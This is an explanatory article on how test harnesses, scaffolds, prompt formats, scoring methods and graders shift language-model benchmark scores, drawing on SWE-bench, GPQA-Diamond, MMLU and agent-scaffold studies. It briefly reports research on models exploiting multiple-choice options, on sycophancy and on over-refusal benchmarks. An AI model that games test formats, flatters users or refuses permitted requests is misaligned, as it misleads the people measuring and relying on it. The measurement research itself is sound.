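# How test harnesses and AI judges change the measured quality of language models

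## How a benchmark score is produced

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. A language model's score is usually the percentage of tasks it gets right. Developers publish scores when they release a model, researchers use them to judge how fast the field is moving, and customers use them to choose between products. A language model by itself only turns text into more text, so it needs a harness to write the prompt, run the commands that its replies call for, end the attempt and mark the result. Every published score therefore depends on both the model and the harness.

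Four benchmarks recur in research on the subject. GPQA-Diamond consists of 198 four-way multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), two experts answered each question correctly and most skilled non-experts got it wrong. GAIA, by Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023), has 466 questions that may require web browsing, file reading and many steps, but each has one short answer, such as the enrolment figure of a particular clinical trial. In SWE-bench, by Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), the model receives a public Python project's code and a bug report or similar request from that project, and must edit the code to resolve it. Epoch AI, an organisation that runs and collates benchmarks, describes a Terminal-Bench task as an instruction to carry out at a computer's command line, with a test script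 to check the result.

Each GPQA-Diamond question takes a single exchange, in which the model receives the question and answers with a letter. SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench are usually run with an agent, meaning a model that works in a loop with tools, so producing a score involves far more software outside the model.

### One task from prompt to percentage

In January 2025 Anthropic published a walk-through of its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixing one bug from SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 SWE-bench tasks that human reviewers had checked for solvability. The model is long out of date, but an ordinary coding evaluation still has the same stages.

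The run began when the software inserted the bug report into a prompt template, which also outlined an approach to the problem. The evaluator chooses what else to put in the prompt. In Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* runs, the prompt also includes the available tools, the token budget (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write) and an instruction not to modify the tests. The instruction matters because the project's own tests determine whether the model passes. Without it, a model might rename a method while sensibly reorganising the code, and fail because the tests still call the old name.

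The prompt then goes to the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets a program send text to a model on a server and get a reply. The evaluator picks a company to host the model, a version of the API, and sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. Even simple tests have no agreed temperature. When Epoch AI compared four public implementations of GPQA-Diamond, it found default temperatures of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.

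On a coding task, the model's first reply is normally a tool call rather than a solution. A tool call is text that names a tool and specifies what to do with it. The scaffold, the part of the harness that runs the model as an agent, carries out the call. It comprises the model's instructions, tools, context handling, retries and stopping rules. In Anthropic's example, the model first called a tool to view the project's files. The scaffold added the list of files to the conversation and sent the conversation back to the model. In later calls, the model created a script to reproduce the bug, ran it, changed the source code and ran the script again.

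Harness designers also choose which tools to offer the model. Anthropic offered two, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The editing tool replaced a passage only if it occurred exactly once in the file, and otherwise returned an error message so that the model could retry. It also required full file paths, because models sometimes got relative paths wrong after changing directory. The widely used mini-SWE-agent only lets the model run commands, and its core loop is about 100 lines long. *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (Gulati, 2025) includes a complete log of the agent working on a toy problem about number sequences. The model is instructed to give exactly one command per reply, and the program extracts the command, runs it and returns the output. If a reply breaks the format, the program returns an error message and continues the loop. The model took four replies to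 finish the toy problem, in which it listed the files, searched them, wrote and ran a script, and submitted its work.

These commands normally run in a container, an isolated software environment that holds the project as it was before the bug was fixed. The evaluator decides what the model can access from the container. Epoch AI blocks network access and deletes the project's later version history because it contains the human programmers' solution.

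The loop also needs a stopping rule. Anthropic's scaffold ran until the model submitted its work or the conversation exceeded 200,000 tokens. The example took 12 steps, but other tasks took more than 100, and some attempts reached the token limit. Epoch AI sets a much larger budget, 2 million tokens plus 20 million re-read from cache, and submits the code as it stands when a run exceeds either limit. Because the evaluator chooses the budget, an attempt cut off at the limit shows only that the model did not finish within that budget.

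A grader then turns the output into a score. The grader can be a matching rule, a test suite, a person or another model. SWE-bench uses a test suite to grade a patch, which is a file that lists the lines to change. The sample patch in SWE-bench's *Evaluation Guide* adds one error type to a line of an algebra library. The grader applies the patch and runs the tests. At least one of them failed before the human fix and passed after it, and a median of 51 others check that the rest of the program still works. The task counts as resolved only if every test passes. The evaluator must also decide how to count tasks that get no verdict because the patch did not apply, the container did not start or the tests timed out. SWE-bench reports these as errors and keeps them in the total, so a machine fault can lower the score as much as a wrong answer.

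The last stage is averaging, and the choice is which tasks to average over. Epoch AI uses 484 of the 500 because 16 do not run reliably on its machines. OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5, and Anthropic 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The omissions make little difference in practice: leaving out Epoch AI's 16 would move one published score for GPT-5 Mini from 59.9% to 59.8%, or 0.1 percentage points. (A percentage point, or point, is the unit for differences between two scores given in per cent.)

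Repeated attempts need a rule as well, since the same model can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, from pass^k, the chance that all of them do. For a model that succeeds three times in four, with independent attempts, three tries give

pass@3 = 1 − 0.25³ ≈ 98%

pass^3 = 0.75³ ≈ 42%

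Both figures describe the same behaviour. A programmer who can discard bad attempts may care about the higher figure, while a company whose agent handles refunds may care about the lower one.

### Two uses of the word "harness"

*What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026) traces the word "harness" to software engineering, where a test harness is a set of scripts and stand-in components that runs a program under controlled conditions. Machine-learning researchers adopted the word for libraries that run many benchmarks on many models. EleutherAI archived the first release of its lm-evaluation-harness in September 2021, under the title *A framework for few-shot language model evaluation*. The package, now called *Language Model Evaluation Harness*, gives all users the same public prompts so that scores in different papers are easier to compare. *Inspect*, a newer library of the same kind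 from the UK AI Security Institute, divides an evaluation into a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The solver may be a single model call or a whole agent scaffold, in which case the agent loop is one component of the harness.

In the other use, the harness is the agent loop, so Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, is a harness and Claude is the model inside it. *Harness Engineering* (2026) traces the popularity of the formula "agent = model + harness" to a series of engineering articles from early 2026. According to Macedo, an evaluation harness observes from outside and assigns a grade afterwards, while an agent harness controls the work as it happens.

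Definitions of an agent harness vary. Macedo's has four elements: a loop, tools, context management and some control that does not depend on the model following instructions. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists six components, and *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) lists eight. Some writers also reserve "scaffold" for what they assemble before a run and "harness" for the software that executes it. Gertler and colleagues drop that distinction because, they argue, systems keep reassembling the scaffold's contents during the run.

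The harness is all the software and settings between a model and its recorded score, including the grader and the averaging rule. The scaffold is the agent loop within the harness. In much of the research on agents, "harness" means only the scaffold. The wider definition works best for measurement because the grader and the averaging rule are outside the agent loop but still affect the score.

### What the number describes

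*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) writes a benchmark score as B(M, H), the score of model M under harness H. In the paper, H is the software around an agent, but it can also include the grader. A leaderboard with one number per model reports B(M, H) without specifying H, which may differ from row to row.

An example with two invented models, Alder and Birch, shows why the omission matters. Each model attempts the same coding tasks under two invented harnesses, Checked and Plain. The Checked harness runs the project's existing tests before it accepts a submission and returns any failures to the model. The Plain harness is otherwise identical but accepts every submission without running the tests.

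| | Plain | Checked | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 60% | 64% | 4 points |
| Birch | 56% | 70% | 14 points |

Alder leads by 4 points under Plain and trails by 6 under Checked. This could happen if Alder usually runs the tests unprompted and Birch often submits broken work. The extra check would then mostly repeat what Alder already does, but turn many of Birch's failures into passes. Birch gains 14 points from the check and Alder gains 4. This difference in the scaffold's effect, 14 − 4 = 10 points, is called the interaction between model and scaffold. If both models had gained 9 points, every score would have changed but the ranking would have stayed the same. A change of harness reverses a ranking only when the trailing model's gain exceeds the leader's by more than the lead. Averaging the two columns puts Birch ahead by 1 point, but including a third harness could reverse that.

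Real models do change places in this way. Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks under three increasingly elaborate harnesses, and a different model came first under each. Chance may explain part of the changes in ranking, because some of the margins were very thin. Kimi K2.6 won under the middle harness by half a point, or one attempt in 200.

Zhang and colleagues point out that people read a score as a property of the model, a measure of the field's progress, or a property of a system that someone could deploy. They regard only the last reading as well defined. A deployed agent is a model in a harness, and benchmarks test the same kind of system. Even this reading requires that the customer run the same model and harness. Leaderboards can also make a system's score look like a model's score. Terminal-Bench reports results for combinations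 of model and agent, but Epoch AI's model pages list only the best combination for each model.

To read a score as a property of the model, one has to account for H. Evaluators often do this with a standard scaffold, which is applied unchanged to every model in a comparison. After its main leaderboard had filled with systems of very different design, the SWE-bench team set up the Bash Only leaderboard, which runs every model in mini-SWE-agent. This removes scaffold differences from the ranking, but the ranking only describes how the models perform under mini-SWE-agent. Similarly, a leaderboard that used only the Plain harness would not show that Birch can reach 70%.

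The alternative is to test each model in its native scaffold, the one its developer ships, such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. Getting a model's best performance during a test is called elicitation, and a standard scaffold may do this well for one model and badly for another. Native scaffolds reduce that risk, but the scaffold then changes along with the model. Epoch AI recommends a standard scaffold for comparing models and leading products such as Claude Code for finding out what the frontier can do. It warns that tailoring the harness to each model risks tuning the harness to the benchmark.

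Progress over time is even harder to judge from scores, because harnesses improve along with models. In 2023 the best result that Jimenez and colleagues obtained on SWE-bench was 1.96%, for Claude 2. In their harness, a search program picked out files that shared words with the bug report and pasted them into the prompt, and the model wrote its patch in one go. Agents have since passed 80% on SWE-bench Verified. Better models account for much of that rise, but Verified is a human-checked subset that leaves out tasks that were impossible as written, and harness changes alone could raise scores considerably. Gertler and colleagues cite a case in which they raised GPT-4's score on a 300-task subset from 2.7% to 28.3%. Epoch AI's scores also rose significantly when it upgraded its scaffold, containers and token limits in February 2026. Its default graph now leaves out the earlier results, which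 would have made the upgrade look like an advance in the models.

How much this matters depends on how many points each part of the evaluation setup moves a score and whether it moves all models' scores equally, which only experiments can show. Test suites can grade code, and matching rules can grade answers as short as GAIA's, but neither can grade an essay or a long research report. Evaluators often grade such work with an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output, which raises the separate question of whether a model can be trusted in that role.

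## Prompt wording and answer format

A GPQA-Diamond question takes only one exchange, but the four public libraries that Epoch AI compared differ in their prompts and default temperatures. Some add a system message, a block of general instructions that comes before the question.

| Library | Instruction to the model | System message | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness | Think step by step | None | 0 |
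| OpenAI's simple-evals | Think step by step, then give the letter on the last line in a fixed form | Varies by model; none for reasoning models | 0.5 |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss | Give the final answer as A, B, C or D | None | 1 |
| Groq's openbench | Give the letter on the last line in a fixed form | "You are a helpful assistant." | 0.5 |

Only EleutherAI's library and simple-evals include an instruction to reason before answering. This instruction can make a large difference to an ordinary chat model's score. In *A, B, C, or Stable?*, Hanna and Feng (2026) added a similar instruction to questions from MMLU, a four-option test covering 57 subjects. GPT-4.1 mini gained 7.3 points and Qwen2.5-7B gained 1.0. A reasoning model is trained to work through a problem before answering, so it does this with or without the instruction.

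Epoch AI tested gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model, on GPQA-Diamond with different prompts and temperatures and got average scores from 74% to 80%. The gap, about 12 of the 198 questions, was not statistically significant, and repeated runs of a single implementation varied about as much. The wording may still affect gpt-oss's scores, but GPQA-Diamond has too few questions to detect a small effect.

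Evaluators often keep random variation out of the results by setting the temperature to 0, which makes the model always choose its most probable next token. However, *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rejects a temperature setting when hosted on Amazon's Bedrock service. In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) used the recommended temperatures, which were 0 for ordinary models and 0.6 to 0.8 for reasoning models. Temperature can therefore differ systematically between the models a study compares.

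### The MMLU discrepancy of 2023

In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by Hugging Face, noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored far lower on MMLU there than in Meta's paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compared three implementations of the test: the original code, Stanford's HELM library and the EleutherAI library behind the leaderboard. Their prompts differed only in details, such as whether the word "Choices" preceded the options. They differed more in how they determined the model's answer.

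The original MMLU code compared the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D as the next token and took the most probable letter as the model's answer. A model could earn the mark even if another token, such as "Zygote" in Hugging Face's example, was more probable than all four letters. HELM used the token that the model would write, so "Zygote" was wrong. EleutherAI's code compared the probabilities of the full answers, each consisting of a letter and the text after it.

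| Model | Original | HELM | EleutherAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

EleutherAI's method lowered LLaMA-65B's score by 15 points, putting it behind Falcon-40B. The same method raised the score of GPT-NeoX-20B, which was close to the 25% expected from guessing under the other methods, so no constant correction could have converted one set of scores into another. The library's contributors then rewrote its MMLU test to match the original. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) still described published MMLU scores as hard to compare, and introduced a leaderboard that used standard prompts and disclosed every raw prompt and prediction.

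### Probabilities, letters and free answers

Scoring by probability, as in the original MMLU code, does not require the model to generate text. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) distinguishes three versions. Symbol scoring lists the options in the prompt and compares the probabilities of their labels. Hybrid scoring also lists the options but compares the probabilities of their text. Cloze scoring puts one option at a time after the question, so the alternatives never appear together.

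Comparing texts requires an adjustment for length. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so longer options tend to score lower. If every token has a probability of 0.5, a two-token option gets 0.25 and a four-token option gets 0.0625. Evaluators therefore often use the average logarithm over the option's n tokens:

score = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

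Both options in the example then get the same score. However, familiar wording can still make a wrong option more probable than a correct one phrased in unusual words. The method is also limited mainly to open-weight models, because companies that sell access to closed models do not always reveal token probabilities.

The usual alternative is to let the model write a reply and have a program extract the letter. The model can reason first, but it can lose the mark if the program does not recognise the form of its answer. With free answers, the prompt omits the options and a grader compares the reply with a reference answer. The grader can be a rule for numbers and formulas, and is often another model for prose.

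The choice among these methods can affect scores more than the prompt's wording does. In *There Is No Neutral Harness*, Parupudi (2026) tested 12 open-weight models on the same 3,679 four-option questions under 26 configurations. In 24 configurations, which combined four prompt formats with six option orders, the model wrote its answer. The other two used cloze scoring. Gemma4-31b scored from 31% to 89%, depending on the configuration. The share of questions that a model answered correctly every time averaged 60% across the six option orders, 40% across the four prompt formats and 31% across the three scoring variants. Gemma4-31b ranked first under the reference configuration but ninth and tenth under the two cloze configurations. Mixtral-8x7b rose from eleventh under the reference configuration to first under one of the cloze configurations, where it led by three questions.

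These figures probably overstate the effect of scoring alone. Cloze scoring hides the alternatives as well as reading probabilities, and Parupudi's design cannot separate the effects of the two changes. Parupudi also did not distinguish wrong answers from replies that the program could not parse. This matters for another result, in which replacing letter labels with digits moved first place from Gemma4-31b to Qwen3-14b under every option order, because a model that replied "B" to a numbered list might have known the answer but been marked wrong. Parupudi does not claim that the effects are the same size in proprietary frontier models.

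### Formatting and option order, then and now

Early research found that even changes in punctuation could have large effects on scores. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, varied capital letters, spacing, separators and the style of list labels on 53 tasks. With ten random formats per task, the median gap between the best and worst formats was 7.5 points. The largest gap reported for LLaMA-2-13B was 76 points. Formats that suited one model often did not suit another, so using a single format for all models could still favour some of them. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, cites early work in which reordering the answer options alone moved accuracy by 13% to 75%.

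Some of this sensitivity came from the grading. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. They attribute much of the apparent sensitivity to probability scoring and to rigid matching rules that reject correct answers worded differently. Sclar and colleagues had used both kinds of grading, either ranking options by probability or checking whether the reply began with the exact expected answer.

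Newer models also seem less sensitive to wording. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five frontier models scored between 0.90 and 1.00 for consistency across paraphrases of the same moral question, whether thinking mode was on or off. Together with Epoch AI's gpt-oss result, this suggests that the swings seen in 2023 are a poor guide to how much wording matters for current frontier models on simple tests.

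Smaller models remain sensitive to option order. Hanna and Feng rotated the options of 1,140 MMLU questions through every starting position. The model's choice changed at least once on 20% of the questions for GPT-4.1 mini, 23% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 31% for Qwen2.5-7B and 55% for Llama-3.1-8B. On ARC-Challenge, a set of easier school science questions, the share ranged from 6% to 30%.

Reordering the answer options can change a model's choices without changing its overall accuracy, because gains on some questions can offset losses on others. When Hanna and Feng told Llama-3.1-8B to reason before answering, its accuracy rose by 6.5 points and became almost equal across the four positions of the correct answer. Yet reordering the options still changed its choice on 53% of questions. An evaluator who looked only at average accuracy by position would have concluded that the order no longer mattered.

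### Choosing an answer and producing one

A multiple-choice prompt contains the correct answer, and the model only has to tell it apart from the wrong ones. Sometimes it can do this without the question. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option from the options alone. It scored 39% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, a ten-option version where guessing gives 10%. On a two-option revision of TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, it scored 83%. These scores show how many clues the options contain, but a model under test may not use them all. Without the training, Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone.

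Raman and colleagues measured what models gain when they have the question too. They ran 27 models on 15 benchmarks, with and without options. Some gain is expected from guessing. If a model can produce the answer to a fraction F of the questions and guesses among k options on the rest, its expected multiple-choice score is

F + (1 − F)/k

A model that scores 60% when it answers freely should therefore score 70% when it chooses from four options. Raman and colleagues call any points above the expected score exploitation, so a score of 85% would include 15 points of exploitation.

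Nearly every model beat the expected score. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning, and the gap was even larger for reasoning models. One innocent explanation, that a model works out an almost correct answer and picks the nearest option, accounted for only about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model succeeded with options and failed without them. The gap may also include correct free answers that the matching rule rejected. Multiple choice remained a good proxy for free answers when models had to reason before seeing the options and then choose immediately.

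Eliminating bad options and testing each candidate are useful skills, but they are little help to someone who asks an open question. Raman and colleagues cite a survey in which only 7.2% of real user queries resembled multiple choice. Chandak and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B hard mathematics problems in both multiple-choice and open-ended form and checked the open-ended answers by rule. Question-by-question agreement between the two results, corrected for chance, was only 0.26 on a scale where 1 is perfect. In 85% of the disagreements, the model picked the correct option but could not produce the answer without the options.

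Longer reasoning does not fully explain why some models do so well when given only the answer options. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 34.3% of 400 legal questions correctly from the options alone, and extended thinking did not change that figure. GPT-5.6 scored 18 points higher. Options can also lower scores. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) describes reasoning models that searched for reasons to justify particular options instead of working through a story about who believes what. Removing the options improved their scores substantially but lowered the score of Qwen3-8B without reasoning from 55.7% to 51.0%.

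### Answer format and measured safety

Gringras examined whether format and scaffolding also change the results of safety benchmarks. The main study covered six models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large 2. Its four benchmarks tested for social bias (BBQ), repeating misconceptions (TruthfulQA), refusing requests that should be answered (XSTest and OR-Bench) and sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's stated opinions. Each score is the percentage of replies that meet the benchmark's definition of safe.

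Gringras tested every model in four configurations. The first was a direct call. The second, ReAct, let the model alternate between reasoning and using simple tools such as a calculator. In the third, a second copy of the model criticised the first copy's answer, which the first copy could then revise. The fourth, map-reduce, split the task into sub-questions, answered each in a separate call and combined the results. Gringras scored 60,112 runs and publicly registered the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. Gringras departed from the plan by adding Mistral Large 2, changing the main statistical model, and adding the sycophancy benchmark after finding that the items first chosen to measure sycophancy tested factual knowledge about AI.

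A smaller experiment compared answer formats. Five of the models answered 220 items both as multiple choice and as open questions. They answered each version twice, once in a direct call and once through a scaffold that sent the whole question to three separate calls and combined their answers, for a total of 4,400 replies. Gringras fixed this design before collecting the data but calls the experiment exploratory.

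| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open answer | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

(Gringras calculated the differences before rounding.)

Switching from multiple choice to open answers also changed the models' ranking on sycophancy. Opus 4.6 rose 32.9 points to 75.0% and took the lead from GPT-5.2, which had scored 57.1% in multiple choice and gained only 2.9 points.

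The two formats were also graded differently. A program extracted the multiple-choice letters, while an LLM judge graded the open answers, so a lenient or strict judge could account for part of any gap. A model checked 30 open BBQ answers and found no lenient verdicts, but no person regraded the answers blind. Some of the MMLU loss also came from questions that made little sense without their options. Leaving out three such items reduced the gap in direct calls from 8.8 to 6.0 points.

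In the main study, the average safety score was 75.9% for direct calls, 75.1% for ReAct and 75.0% with the critic. Both drops were within the 2-point margin that Gringras had set in advance as negligible. Map-reduce scored 68.6%, which was 7.3 points below direct calls. Gringras had built the software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, but the map-reduce loss was still 5.6 points with that model excluded.

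For some models, much of that loss came from a change of format inside the scaffold. When map-reduce split a multiple-choice question, the sub-questions usually left out the options. Gringras logged 150 map-reduce runs, in which option labels appeared in 75 of the original prompts but in only 8 of the 423 sub-question prompts. Only the final call, which combined the results, received the options again. Gringras then restored the options to every call on 200 BBQ and TruthfulQA items. This recovered 91% of the loss for Opus 4.6, 66% for DeepSeek, 63% for Mistral and 40% for GPT-5.2, but none for Llama 4. The restored prompts also included an instruction to consider the options, which may have helped.

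Map-reduce changed the average score on sycophancy by only 0.4 points because large changes in opposite directions cancelled out. The share of non-sycophantic answers fell from 49.0% to 32.2% for Opus 4.6 and rose from 11.0% to 29.8% for Llama 4, so the scaffold's effect differed by 35.6 points between the two models. One possible reason is that Opus more often copied the user's politics, values or opinions into its sub-questions. It did so on 50% of items, compared with 26% for Llama 4, and gave far fewer independent answers on those items, although this correlation does not establish the cause.

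The wording of instructions inside a scaffold can also change current models' scores substantially when it changes what the models look for. Gringras ran chains that all made the same four calls but differed in how strongly they told the model to look for bias. The mildest version changed BBQ accuracy by less than 4 points for every model. The most forceful lowered it by 2.3 points for Opus 4.6 and 22.0 for Mistral, largely because models said the answer was unknown when the passage contained it. A similarly forceful instruction to look for misconceptions raised TruthfulQA scores by as much as 18.7 points (for Llama 4).

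The grading method changed the results even when the replies stayed the same. An earlier version of the study had used a keyword classifier to detect refusals on XSTest and OR-Bench. Gringras later returned to the LLM judge specified in the original plan and found that the classifier would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings. An apparent 14.2-point fall for DeepSeek became a 3.6-point rise, and the share of map-reduce calls that seemed to leak information dropped from 39.3% to 4.4%. A second model, Opus 4.6, agreed with the judge on 94.7% of the replies in a check sample. This supports the judge over the keyword classifier, although two models can make the same mistakes.

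## How the scaffold around an agent changes what it achieves

Gringras's map-reduce scaffold lowered scores partly because it left the answer options out of some calls. A coding agent may call its model a hundred times during one task, and before each call the scaffold determines what input the model receives, what actions it can take and whether the run continues. A poor choice before any one of these calls can make the agent fail a task that its model could have solved.

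### Four scaffold designs

Most agents use a version of ReAct, the loop of reasoning and tool use that Yao and colleagues introduced in 2022. The scaffold adds each tool result to the conversation before the model's next turn, so the model can change its plan at any point, but it has to keep track of its own progress.

A planner-then-executor scaffold uses a separate model call to divide the task into steps, which later calls carry out. This can keep a weaker model focused on the task. However, if the planner misidentifies which file contains a bug, the later steps build on the mistake unless the scaffold prompts the model for a new plan.

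Triframe, a scaffold from the AI evaluation organisation METR, makes several model calls at each step. It uses one call to get advice, several to propose actions and several more to rate the proposals, then carries out the action with the best rating. This can stop a bad command before it runs, but the extra calls cost money, and a model that rates its own proposals may miss its own mistakes.

mini-SWE-agent is a ReAct loop whose only tool is the command line. In the four scaffolds that *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) compares with it, the model makes structured calls to named tools instead. By default mini-SWE-agent keeps the full conversation, according to *You don't need long context* (2026), so a long task can fill the context window, the maximum amount of text that the model can take in at once.

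Complete scaffolds differ in many ways, so comparing their scores does not show which part caused a difference. Fan, Zhang and colleagues built their own ReAct scaffold so they could vary its tools, context handling and planning separately (*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, 2026). They tested three sizes of Nemotron-3 and one Mistral model on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.1.

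In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared existing scaffolds instead. They ran five models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3, in OpenHands, DeepSeek Harness, PI and openJiuwen. With two native model-scaffold pairings added, they tested 66 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. Model rankings changed between scaffolds. To find out why, Li and colleagues read logs of the same model attempting the same task in different scaffolds.

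### Tools and their descriptions

The scaffold describes each tool to the model, including the arguments a call must contain. Fan and colleagues compared the command line alone with a full set of tools for reading, searching and editing files, and changed the instructions to match.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified, all tools | SWE-bench Verified, command line | Terminal-Bench, all tools | Terminal-Bench, command line |
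|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% | 10.2% | 13.5% | 3.4% |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% | 42.4% | 28.1% | 23.6% |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% | 69.4% | 44.9% | 50.6% |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 68.6% | 45.4% | 37.1% | 43.8% |

The smallest model kept calling tools that the scaffold no longer offered, and 66% of its command-line runs on Terminal-Bench ended with such calls. The largest model packed several operations into each command, which cut its costs on SWE-bench Verified by 53%. Mistral ended 33% of its SWE-bench runs without editing a file when it had only the command line, compared with 1% when it had all the tools. On Terminal-Bench, however, it scored higher with only the command line.

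The Terminal-Bench differences for the three larger models were not statistically significant, since each model attempted only 89 tasks, once per setting. Removing the editing tools also removed the automatic code checks that ran after each edit, so these figures measure the effect of the whole interface, not just the number of tools.

### Results and error messages

When a tool call fails, a scaffold can end the run or return the error for the model to read. Fan and colleagues' scaffold returns every tool error as an ordinary result. After each edit to a Python file, it also runs a quick check for faults such as undefined names, so the model can fix them before using a turn to run the tests.

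A command that never finishes produces no error, and PI's shell has no default time limit to stop it. Li and colleagues found 34 PI runs stuck in a final command that never returned, on Terminal-Bench 4 and TUA-Bench, a test of general command-line work.

One TUA-Bench task was to move a text box in an image. Under both PI and openJiuwen, Kimi K3 started the image editor GIMP without an instruction to quit, so GIMP waited for more input. Under PI, the command hung until the 40-minute deadline, so Kimi had no chance to react and the run produced no file. Under openJiuwen, the shell stopped the command after 300 seconds and reported a timeout. Kimi then worked out that its script lacked the quit instruction, found the image, checked it and passed. The pass was partly luck, because GIMP had already saved the image.

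The same default can be harmless for a different model. GPT-6 Astra set its own time limits on 56% to 67% of its shell calls under PI, and it got its best scores there on two of the three benchmarks.

Li and colleagues also classified the response to each failure signal that the agent could act on in ten pairs of Terminal-Bench 4 runs. Each pair used the same model and task, with one run under OpenHands and the other under PI. The model started 180 of the 192 responses itself. Diagnoses or targeted fixes accounted for 133 responses and resolved the problem 116 times. Changing strategy was rarer but worked all 16 times. Repeating the failed action made up 11% of responses in failed runs and 1% in successful ones.

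### Shortening old context

Every file and test log that an agent reads takes up space in the context window. Some scaffolds end the run when the window is full, even if the model has not finished its edits. Others replace old tool results with short placeholders or ask a model to summarise them.

Fan and colleagues tested several of these shortening methods with context windows of 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. At 32,000 tokens, 79% of SWE-bench runs overflowed without shortening, and shortening raised the average success rate by 35.7 points. At 128,000 tokens, 9% overflowed without shortening, and the gain was 2.7 points. Success rates differed little between methods. They also gave some agents a tool for retrieving the original text of shortened results, but the models rarely used it and scored no higher with it.

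Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, compared two configurations of a single scaffold. The control kept the full conversation and stopped when the window was full. The alternative made three changes:

- Once the prompt filled half the window, it shortened old tool results, keeping the newest four in full. Each older result kept only its beginning and end, within a limit that halved as the result's age doubled.
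- When the model repeated a failing command or kept reading without making an edit, the scaffold told it to try something else.
- Safeguards corrected the form of test commands, blocked forbidden commands and kept long setup output out of the conversation.

In one run, the first rule cut a result from 26,684 characters to 512. Lewis's main tests used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small open-weight model, on SWE-bench Verified and two other sets of coding tasks.

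| Benchmark | Tasks | Window (tokens) | Solved by control | Solved by alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 169 | 20,480 | 43 | 72 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 169 | 43,008 | 76 | 87 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 169 | 262,144 | 102 | 101 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 316 | 49,152 | 31 | 72 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 316 | 262,144 | 101 | 99 |
| FeatureBench | 183 | 47,104 | 2 | 3 |
| FeatureBench | 183 | 262,144 | 5 | 5 |

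Three other models also solved more tasks with the alternative in the smallest window. Lewis did not test the three changes separately. On SWE-bench Verified, however, the advantage vanished in the largest window even though the stall detection and safeguards remained in place, which suggests that shortening produced most of the gain. FeatureBench is a partial exception. In the largest window, the number of solved tasks did not change, but the average share of target tests that passed still rose from 23.9% to 30.7%.

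Much of the gain came from letting the agent continue. In the smallest window, the agent took 6,517 turns in total with the alternative and 3,280 with the control. Lewis ran each task once per configuration and had tuned the shortening rule partly on tasks from the same benchmarks, so the gains may differ in size elsewhere.

Other evidence also suggests that shortening the context helps mainly when the context window runs out of space. *Bud ContextCompact 2.0* (2026) ran Qwen3.8-27B, with a window of about 49,000 tokens, on the same SWE-bench tasks under a "long" and a "short" condition. On the first 60 tasks in the long condition, summarising old context raised the number solved from 27 to 35, a difference just short of statistical significance. In the short condition, it raised the number only from 44 to 45 in 98 paired runs. Frontier models now have much larger windows. When Li and colleagues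 ran Kimi K3 in openJiuwen, the scaffold compressed the context on only one of 63 Terminal-Bench 4 tasks.

Shortening the context can also do harm. *ProcCtrlBench* (2026) describes agents that had to rediscover facts because their scaffold compressed the information before they could use it. It also describes the opposite fault, in which outdated material stays in the context window and takes up space needed for the task.

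### Retrying and stopping

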